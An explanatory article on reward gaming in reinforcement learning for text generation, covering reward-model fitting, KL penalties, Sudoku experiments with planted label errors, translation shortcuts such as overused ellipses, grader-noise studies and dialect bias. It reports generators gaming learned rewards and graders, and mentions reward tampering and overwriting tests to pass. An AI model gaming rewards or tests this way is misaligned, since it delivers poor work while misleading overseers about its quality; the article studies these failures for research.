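# Reward gaming in reinforcement learning for text generation

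## How a text generator is trained on a learned reward

Reward gaming in text generation is the production of poor text that an automatic scoring model rates highly. It can arise when developers train a text generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that received higher rewards. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or translation, so developers ask people to judge sample texts, fit a second model to those judgments, and use that model's score as the reward. The score only estimates what people would think, so it can be too high for some texts, and training makes the generator more likely to produce those texts.

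*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which language models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, with varying degrees of optimization against the learned score. The most heavily optimized model wrote garbled summaries that the reward model scored highly but human judges did not. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In its summaries of quite different posts, somebody also "stubbornly" does something or puts it off, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the text often closes with a misspelled plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

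People use the same kind of reward because lighter training on it worked well. Human judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

### Fitting a reward model to human judgments

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, break the procedure into three steps:

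1. Collect rating data: sample texts with human judgments attached. A judgment may be a score, a marking of the erroneous words, or a choice between two texts written for the same source.
2. Fit a reward model, which takes a source and a text and returns a score. This score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that people actually want.
3. Train the generator, also called the policy, by reinforcement learning on the reward model's score. The inputs for this step come from a separate dataset for the task.

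Where the rating data consists of choices between two texts, the second step needs a way to turn wins and losses into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let $x$ be the source, $y_w$ the text that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The model assigns each text a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

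where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the rating data. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

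A comparison records which text raters preferred, but not why. Relying on any feature that separates preferred texts from rejected ones in the rating data will lower the reward model's loss, whether or not raters cared about that feature. Developers test the reward model on held-out rating data, but a good score there is evidence only about the kinds of text that raters saw.

Several of Pang and colleagues' experiments use a classifier as a simpler reward model. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that the text is acceptable.

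### Training the generator

Before reinforcement learning begins, the generator has already learned to imitate. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability that it gives to a whole text $y$ is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Maximum-likelihood training raises this quantity on texts that people wrote. It has two well-known weaknesses. The model is trained to continue human text, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. The objective also does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms, as Stiennon and colleagues point out.

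Reinforcement learning treats the same process as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the source plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and each action may earn a reward $r_t$. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, where the generator itself samples $y$ and $R$ is the sum of the $r_t$. Developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to $\theta$, because choosing a token is a discrete step. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this with an identity. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the generator. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

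$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over sampled texts, so a computer can estimate it by sampling. Splitting the logarithm into tokens, and crediting each token only with the reward that comes from its own position onwards, gives the form that Pang and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big[\hat{Q}_t - b\big], \qquad \hat{Q}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

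The baseline $b$ is a typical reward, such as the average over the last 50 updates. Training raises the probability of a text that scores above the baseline and lowers the probability of one that scores below it.

If the reward model scores only complete texts, every token in a text receives the same credit, so the update does not distinguish a sentence that deserved the score from a stray phrase that the reward model happens to favor. Many developers use a later algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to prevent sudden collapses in reward. Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of algorithm does not matter for reward gaming, because an algorithm that reliably finds high-scoring text will find it whether or not the score is right.

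The standard safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference model, the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The average of the difference in the inner brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ holds the generator closer to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.7 points for a text that has become a thousand times more probable than it was under the reference model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its output near the texts on which the reward model was trained. Developers usually spread the penalty over the tokens and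 add the reward model's score at the end of the text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The best possible generator under this objective multiplies each text's original probability by an exponential of its reward, so the penalty weakens the effect of a falsely high score but does not remove it.

The KL penalty does not guard against a reward with the wrong sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of KL-penalized training to language models, describes a coding bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. Its output was still intelligible.

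The method has changed little since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same penalized objective for current language models. It also describes variants in which another AI model does the rating, or in which a program, such as a mathematics checker or a set of software tests, replaces the reward model.

### Reward gaming and reward hacking

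Reward gaming usually means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls or stays flat. Pang and colleagues use the term broadly for text generation, to describe a model that converges to high rewards during training while producing low-quality text with undesirable patterns. They avoid the more familiar term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, where a system changes the mechanism that computes its reward, for example by running code that rewrites the score. A generator that games its reward produces texts that the reward model scores too highly, without changing the reward model itself.

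The older term, "reward hacking", has since become more ambiguous. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two current uses. One is exploiting a faulty reward during training, which is the subject here. The other is cheating on a task that a user sets, such as by overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. The two often occur together, but a model can cheat on a user's task even if no faulty reward taught it to.

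In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early dialogue example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The reward was the value of the items an agent ended up with, or zero if the two sides failed to agree. No human rated the language. When the researchers updated both agents at once, the agents' messages diverged from human language, since nothing in the reward required English. The researchers then froze one agent and gave the other an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. People could converse with the resulting agents. Pang and colleagues cite the case for its nonsensical sentences, a description that fits the abandoned set-up with joint updates better than the final one.

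Against the frozen partner, the final agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for the purely imitative agent. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitative agent's 4.7, because more negotiations ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who walked away. Although the rule for scoring a deal was exact, the proxy failed because the simulated partner did not respond as a human negotiator would.

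### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked under what conditions a proxy could never mislead at all. (The conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), another sign of how loosely the two terms sit.) Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

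$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can avoid this only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Short summaries of the theorem, including the one in Pang and colleagues' paper, often omit the case of identical rankings.

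A proxy reward can rank every text correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a generator can write three texts, whose true scores are 1, 0.6 and 0 and whose proxy scores are 1, 0.4 and 0. A generator that always writes the middle text has an average true score of 0.6 and an average proxy score of 0.4. One that picks the best or the worst text with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the second generator higher, while the true reward ranks it lower, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Comparing only policies that are already nearly optimal does not, in general, solve this problem. If the comparison is limited to a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still never reverse the true order of two policies.

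If training continues on that proxy in the same example, the generator ends up always writing the best text, and no harm follows. The theorem establishes that a misleading step exists somewhere, but not how likely training is to take it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It also counts cases where some excellent behaviour earns a low proxy score, though optimizing the proxy would be unlikely to find such behaviour anyway. They advise assuming that a learned reward is hackable and validating the trained policy before deploying it.

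Later work has tried to make the question more usable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition and, in one of its results, applies it to just two policies, the reference model and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. This is close to what a developer wants to know, which is whether moving from the first policy to the second raised the score and lowered the quality.

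### The Sudoku test bed

To study a reward model's mistakes on real text, researchers must measure the true quality of thousands of outputs and know which features of the rating data caused the mistakes. Both are hard with natural language. Any set of rated translations contains many accidental links between words and ratings, and a researcher cannot easily add or remove one without changing the others. Pang and colleagues therefore built a toy task alongside their experiments on real text.

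A valid Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid of digits in which no row, column or three-by-three block repeats a digit. The researchers write each grid row by row as a string of 81 digits. The generator receives the first $k$ digits, with $k$ drawn at random between 36 and 80, and must write the rest. As in other text tasks, the right continuation depends on the given opening, but here a few lines of code can check exactly whether the finished grid is valid. The true reward is the share of valid grids. The proxy is a small neural classifier, trained on grids labelled valid or invalid, that outputs the probability that a grid is valid. Because the researchers compose the rating data, they can plant one particular flaw in it and observe how it affects the generator.

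The generator is tiny, with 43,000 parameters. It is trained first by maximum likelihood and then by REINFORCE with the KL penalty. Pang and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that gave the highest proxy reward on validation data. This choice favours gaming, but a developer with no other measure of quality might well make it too. They claim to show that gaming can happen in such a system and leave open how easily it happens elsewhere. In all three versions they ran, the generator earned high rewards for grids that were mostly invalid.

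The versions correspond to three sources of error in a learned reward. Annotators may mislabel a whole group of texts in the same way, for instance by marking every long paragraph as effective negotiation, and the reward model then learns the false label. Even if every label is correct, the rating data may contain a spurious correlation, as when all the translations that mention the United Nations happen to be good. Under covariate shift, the generator produces texts unlike any in the rating data, so the reward model's training did not determine how to score them.

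## Annotation errors that teach the reward model a false pattern

In the first version of the Sudoku task, Pang and colleagues used rating data with one million grids, half labeled "valid" and half labeled "invalid". They deliberately labeled 500 grids "valid" that broke the rules of Sudoku, or 0.05% of the total. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

In the slides for their conference talk, Pang and colleagues give a similar example in ordinary text, where careless annotators mark everything containing "according to Wikipedia" as truthful.

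The grids labeled "invalid" included 100,000 random invalid grids, 100,000 valid grids with between 1 and 80 cells removed, and 300,000 valid grids with two cells swapped. The swapped grids trained the classifier to detect small errors, and the shortened ones kept the generator from earning a reward by stopping early. After training on 900,000 grids, the classifier was 99.3% accurate on a held-out test set of 50,000. When the researchers then gave it 1,000 full-length invalid grids that ended in 7, it classified all of them as valid.

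A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the 500,000 supposedly valid grids, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Reinforcement learning on the classifier's score then raised the average reward above 0.8. The share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85%, compared with 0.1% of the reference continuations. Fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training, although a reward of 0.85 should mean that about 85% are valid, since the reward estimates the probability that a grid is valid. A second run showed the same pattern when its baseline was a fitted estimate of the expected reward instead of a running average.

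The same 500 labels did little visible harm to a generator trained by imitation, where they were one example in a thousand, but great harm under reinforcement learning. The reward model learned a general rule from them, and training against that reward made the pattern common.

### Why the classifier accepts every grid ending in 7

The rule "a grid is valid if it obeys Sudoku or ends in 7" fits every label in the classifier's training data. A classifier lowers its loss by matching its predicted probability to the share of positive labels among similar inputs. Every full-length grid ending in 7 in the data was labeled valid, so accepting such grids never raised the loss.

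The test set could not reveal the fault either. It was a random 5% of the data and contained about 25 of the mislabelled grids, so the classifier was scored as correct when it accepted them. Correcting those 25 labels would have lowered the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The classifier got about 350 test grids (0.7%) wrong, and nearly all of these were ordinary mistakes on other grids.

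Pang and colleagues also tried 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 but were too short. The classifier rejected all of them because it had seen 100,000 shortened grids, all labeled "invalid", and this evidence outweighed the last digit. The false rule determined the score only where the rating data contained no evidence against it.

### Random errors and concentrated errors

Five hundred wrong labels in a million would be almost harmless if they fell at random. Suppose that a share $p$ of the texts in some group is truly good, and that annotators flip each label with probability $e$, whatever the text. A good text keeps its label with probability $1-e$, and a bad one gains a good label with probability $e$. The share of good labels in the group is then

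$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e.$$

If a random 10% of labels are flipped ($e = 0.1$), two groups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.2 have measured rates of 0.82 and 0.26. The gap shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, but the better group still has the higher rate as long as $e$ is below one half. Random errors in choices between two texts also shrink the gap without changing the order, as long as fewer than half the choices are reversed. If raters reverse a quarter of their choices at random, a text that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 70%, and its score advantage under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.2 points to 0.85.

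Random annotation errors still affect the generator when training uses a KL penalty. If the reward is a classifier's probability and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, the errors multiply the reward by $1-2e$ and add a constant. This changes the best generator in the same way as raising the penalty's weight from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-2e)$. With one label in five wrong, the weight is effectively two-thirds higher, and the generator stays closer to the reference model than the developer intended.

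Errors concentrated in one kind of text have a different effect, because they make $e$ much higher for that group than elsewhere. If annotators mislabel 80% of a group, $1-2e$ is −0.6 for that group, and its bad texts get good labels more often than its good texts do. If the group makes up 1% of the data, these mistakes add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate.

In the Sudoku data, every grid ending in 7 was invalid but labeled "valid", an error rate of 100%. About half of the other grids were valid and labeled as such. The labels therefore rated the worst group highest. If the 500 wrong labels had been spread randomly across all invalid grids, about one invalid grid in a thousand would have been labeled "valid", regardless of its last digit.

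### How much of the result comes from the design

The figure of 0.05% makes the experiment sound more alarming than it is, because the wrongly labelled grids were the only ones in the data that ended in 7. Roughly one grid in nine would end in 7 in an ordinary sample, so the classifier would also have seen about 55,000 correctly labelled invalid grids with that ending, compared with 500 wrong ones. The researchers removed all of these correctly labelled grids, along with every valid grid ending in 7. Annotators who misjudge a kind of text will usually label some of it correctly, and the experiment does not show how many correct labels would keep the classifier from learning the false rule. It also does not include a run with 500 randomly placed errors for comparison.

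The small scale of the experiment and choosing $\beta$ to maximise the proxy reward also favour gaming. A tiny generator that struggles to write up to 45 correct digits can easily write a final 7. The researchers tried $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and note that a larger value may lower the proxy reward and raise the true one. The experiment does establish that overall accuracy on held-out labels is almost no help in detecting a concentrated error. Later studies will have to test whether such errors ruin larger models under less contrived conditions.

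### Random noise in language-model training

Several groups have measured the effect of faulty rewards on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In these tasks, a grader (a program or another language model) replaces the reward model and judges whether each output is correct. Researchers can deliberately corrupt the grader's verdicts and still compute the true reward. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for one prompt. The credit each output receives, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

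Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this procedure. Let $a$ be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong output (a false positive) and $b$ the probability that it rejects a right one (a false negative), and suppose both are the same for all outputs. If $p$ is now the share of wrong outputs, $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

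$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = 1 - a - b.$$

The other factors on the right-hand side are positive, so wrong outputs die out when $J$ is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. Even when $J$ is positive, they die out more slowly than they would under a perfect grader. For symmetric errors, $J$ equals $1-2e$, the same factor as in the formula for labels. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Python problems, the direction reversed at $J = 0$, as predicted.

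This formula leaves out the KL penalty and describes training without a time limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, reports that when Rad and colleagues add the penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong outputs that depends on $J$, so noise can lower the final result as well as delay it. Noise also lowers the result when the training budget is limited. In the experiment on Python problems, the model scored 20.8 after clean training. At $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

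Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight language model, on 374 short programming problems and flipped test results at random. In their main series, a flip reversed the verdict on every output for a prompt at once. The average reward, measured with the true tests, was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in reward runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

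Flipping all the results in a group with probability $e$ is a mild form of noise, because it only reverses the sign of each advantage, so the expected advantage is $1-2e$ times the clean one. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped the results of single outputs, a 10% rate lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.864. Some models tolerate less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

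These results do not carry over directly to a learned reward model. In the main experiments, the researchers drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the errors averaged out over training. A fitted reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so random label errors can average out only during fitting, and only if the rating data contains enough similar examples. Any error that remains after fitting consistently rewards a particular kind of text. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not represent such persistent blind spots.

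### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error directly. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or output, such as a keyword. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps and built one fault at a time into the grader. The table gives the percentage of sums that each trained model got right in a single attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

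| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts half of all wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects half of all right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Systematic: rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Systematic: accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Systematic: accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
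| Systematic: accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic rejection did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark that triggered it. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only slowed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by repeating English words. Systematic acceptance did much more harm. Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its right answers.

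The two keywords led to different results because different habits came with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the sum. One that wrote "python" produced a piece of code, did not run it, and made up an answer. Egashira and colleagues express this as a conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain a trigger $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of output $y$ under a perfect grader, then

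$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A trigger has a positive value if outputs containing it are better than average. The researchers trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. Models collapsed when the trigger was frequent and had a negative value. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs, repeated its instructions over and over and had a true reward of 0.02. Rewarding "let me verify", which had a similar negative value but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, did no damage because ordinary training eliminated the phrase before it could spread. Triggers with a positive value left the model stuck at a middling level of performance.

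The grader's overall error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues narrowed a false-positive rule so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models were worse.

In an additional test, the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the outputs that contained the word. Training no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule, and training was close to normal. A group in which every label is wrong, like the Sudoku grids ending in 7, is therefore the easiest to exploit, and annotators who label half of such a group correctly may do far less damage. The collapse also occurred across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never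 wrote "python" during training, so the same fault did not harm it.

### Errors in graders that people actually use

Planted faults show what can happen, but researchers chose them to be easy to study. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) instead audits existing graders for mathematics. It describes a way to prove a grader wrong without human judgment by rewriting a reference answer. If the rewrite keeps the answer's meaning, any rejection is a false negative; if it changes the meaning, any acceptance is a false positive. The audit treats these errors as systematic, since a grader that fails on one form of answer will fail on it again.

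Some natural false positives are as damaging as the planted ones. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that tended to accept any answer containing a phrase that sounds like the start of reasoning. After a generator was trained against this grader, 94% of the generator's outputs were "Thought Process:". Against another such grader, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These graders are more like reward models than software tests are, because they too are neural networks that judge text.

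Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much milder effect with software tests. A widely used collection of programming problems has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems with the original tests as the reward, and another copy with about a hundred stricter tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times without a KL penalty and fixed the main analysis in advance. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new problems scored with the stricter tests, the two versions differed by 0.2 points, and the difference was very unlikely to exceed 0.75.

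About half of the programs that only the lax tests accepted were wrong. The stricter tests rejected the rest because of flaws in those tests or in the test set-up. In 12% of the groups that contained any accepted program, every accepted one was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive credit. False positives persisted throughout training, but their share did not grow. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained model, and on the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 wrong programs were different.

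The contrast probably arises because an empty answer or a stock opening works on every question, so each success strengthens the same habit, while a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is no use on the next. If so, a wrong label matters most when it attaches to a feature the generator can reproduce anywhere, such as a final 7. Zhang's result covers small models and 400 training steps, so it does not rule out growth over longer runs or in larger models.

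Systematic errors without such a feature can still lower quality. In one experiment summarized by Gupta and Joshi, researchers replaced correct reference answers to math problems with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The damage can also extend beyond the trained task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained small models on mathematics with both artificial and real grader errors. According to the survey, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on uncorrected noisy rewards dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

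Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a generator can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. In their survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, so the agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used more varied models.

Their survey mostly leaves out reward models fitted to human preferences, which are the closest match to the Sudoku classifier. It does cite one study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which label errors depended on features of the items compared. In some settings, these errors significantly worsened the performance of a leading method designed to withstand noisy labels, and a method with no explicit defence against noise often did better.

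## Accidental correlations in the rating data

A reward model can learn a false pattern even when every label in the rating data is right. People rate only a sample of texts, and in any sample some features accompany high ratings without being the reason for them. The choice of texts can cause this if the good ones happen to share a feature that the bad ones lack. The choice of raters can also cause it. If most of them like one variety of English, they will rate texts in that variety higher even on tasks where it doesn't affect quality. Checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal either problem.

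### A rule that every valid grid obeys

In the second version of Pang and colleagues' Sudoku task, all the labels were correct. The rating data consisted of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The last nine numbers of a grid form its bottom row, which never repeats a digit in a valid grid but does in 99.9% of the invalid ones. This is about what chance would produce, since nine random digits are all different with probability $9!/9^9$, or roughly one in a thousand. A bottom row without repeats is far from enough to make a grid valid, but in this data such a row almost always belongs to a valid grid.

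A program that looked only at the bottom row would therefore label about 99.95% of the grids correctly. The reward model reached 99.9% on held-out grids, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it learned the rules of Sudoku or only a small part of them.

The researchers then trained the generator on this reward. The table gives counts of its outputs during the first 1,500 training steps, with the average reward in parentheses.

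| Last nine numbers | Valid grid | Invalid grid |
|---|---|---|
| Some digit repeats | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |
| No digit repeats | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |

Of the outputs without a repeat, 92.8% were invalid. Across all outputs, the average reward was about 0.96, but only 6.6% of the grids were valid. Turning an invalid grid without repeats into a valid one raised the reward by 0.016, so the generator had little incentive to learn the rest of the rules.

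Bayes' rule shows why the same feature was a good sign in the rating data and a useless one during training. Let $v$ be the share of valid grids and $q$ the share of invalid grids that have no repeat in the last nine numbers. Then

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{no repeat}) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,q}.$$

In the rating data, $v = 0.5$ and $q \approx 0.001$, which gives 99.9%. Among the generator's outputs, $v = 0.066$ and $q = 0.90$, which gives 7.2%. All the labels were correct, but the reward model learned a relationship that held for random invalid grids and not for the kind the generator wrote.

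The reward model probably relied on more than the bottom row. A model that checked only that row would have scored outputs with repeats there near zero, but they averaged 0.670. Random grids break the rules almost everywhere, so any row, column or block would have separated the two classes about as well. The generator starts from at least the first four rows of a valid grid, and practically no invalid grid in the rating data had four rows without repeats. The reward model may therefore have rewarded outputs for digits that the generator did not write.

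The table also does not include results for the generator before reinforcement learning, when it may already have avoided repeats after imitating valid grids. The table is therefore not a measure of how much reinforcement learning spread the pattern, though it is good evidence that the reward was wrong. Unlike in the first Sudoku experiment, the rating data contained no near misses with two swapped cells, which would have forced the reward model to check more than one row.

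### Safe words in translation

Pang and colleagues found similar shortcuts in real rating data, where they had not planted any. They used translations from the WMT machine translation competitions, including some written by humans as well as those from competing systems. Professional annotators had marked errors in the translations under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). For each Chinese-to-English translation, an annotator marked up to five of the most serious errors as major or minor.

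From these markings the researchers trained a scorer that estimates, for each token, the probability that it lies outside any error. The scorer starts from a translation model and reads the source sentence and the whole translation, including the words after the one it is judging. Its output is the token's reward $r_t$. (A paragraph of experimental details calls the reward the probability that a token is erroneous. This must be a slip, since the main text and the results have it the other way round.)

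Annotators had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked. During reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, the share of sampled translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters, and the scorer gave the ellipses rewards close to 1 throughout. The total reward also rose, but BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, fell from 23.1 for the starting model to at most 21.0 in any run of reinforcement learning.

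When the researchers retrained the scorer and the translator, the translator overused a different expression. In one run it was the word "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the tokens in the rating data. About 95% of its occurrences there were error-free. The translator rendered a sentence about 66 countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus as saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another translation, many people "have been able to conduct attention". In a third run, the phrase "in accordance with" became common.

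These words were linked to high ratings only if annotators marked them less often than the average token, and Pang and colleagues do not report that average. If 10% of all tokens lie inside an error, "conduct", at 5%, is marked half as often as the average token. If the overall figure is 5%, "conduct" is average, and if it is 3%, "conduct" is marked more often than average. The limit of five errors per translation suggests that most tokens in long translations go unmarked, but in the one annotated sentence that the paper prints, about half of the words are inside an error. The evidence for the ellipsis is stronger, because only 1.7% of ellipses were marked.

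Even an average word could spread under this reward, because the total is a sum over tokens and each extra token with a score near 1 adds almost a full point. At $\beta = 0.1$, one point offsets the penalty for a text that has become about 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model. Filler such as "have been able to conduct the" adds several safe tokens at once. It may also be better to compare "conduct" with the word it replaces than with the average token, since that word is often a verb that the model would have had to choose correctly. The experiment's results may therefore partly reflect a reward for padding and for avoiding difficult words.

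The annotators' labels were reasonable for the text they saw. The competing systems mostly used ellipses correctly, so annotators rarely had reason to mark one as an error. The scorer gave credit for ellipses even where the generator misplaced them. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing specific tokens would only lead the generator to others, perhaps harder to notice. The three runs produced three different habits, which fits that suspicion, but the researchers did not test it by banning a token.

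### Who rates, and whose texts

A preference shared by the raters can enter the reward just as a feature of the texts can. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers of 1,843 comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from White Mainstream English into African American Language. After translation, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but after translation it preferred an answer that disclosed a PIN.

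It is less clear whether the models penalize African American Language itself. All 17 scored mainstream texts higher than their machine translations into the variety. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs without machine translation, mostly social media posts with mainstream equivalents written by people. On these, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translations may explain part of the first result, since linguistics students who speak the variety rated the output of one of the translation programs at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The comparison without machine translation is also limited, because the models scored each text without a prompt.

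Neither test shows that the bias came from the raters. Developers publish little about who annotated most preference data, so researchers can rarely compare the raters with the people who will use the system. A reward model may also be less accurate on a language variety because its training data contained little of it. Pang and colleagues cite a case in which training a generator on human feedback amplified one-sided views on political issues. The researchers who found this attributed it to an unrepresentative group of annotators.

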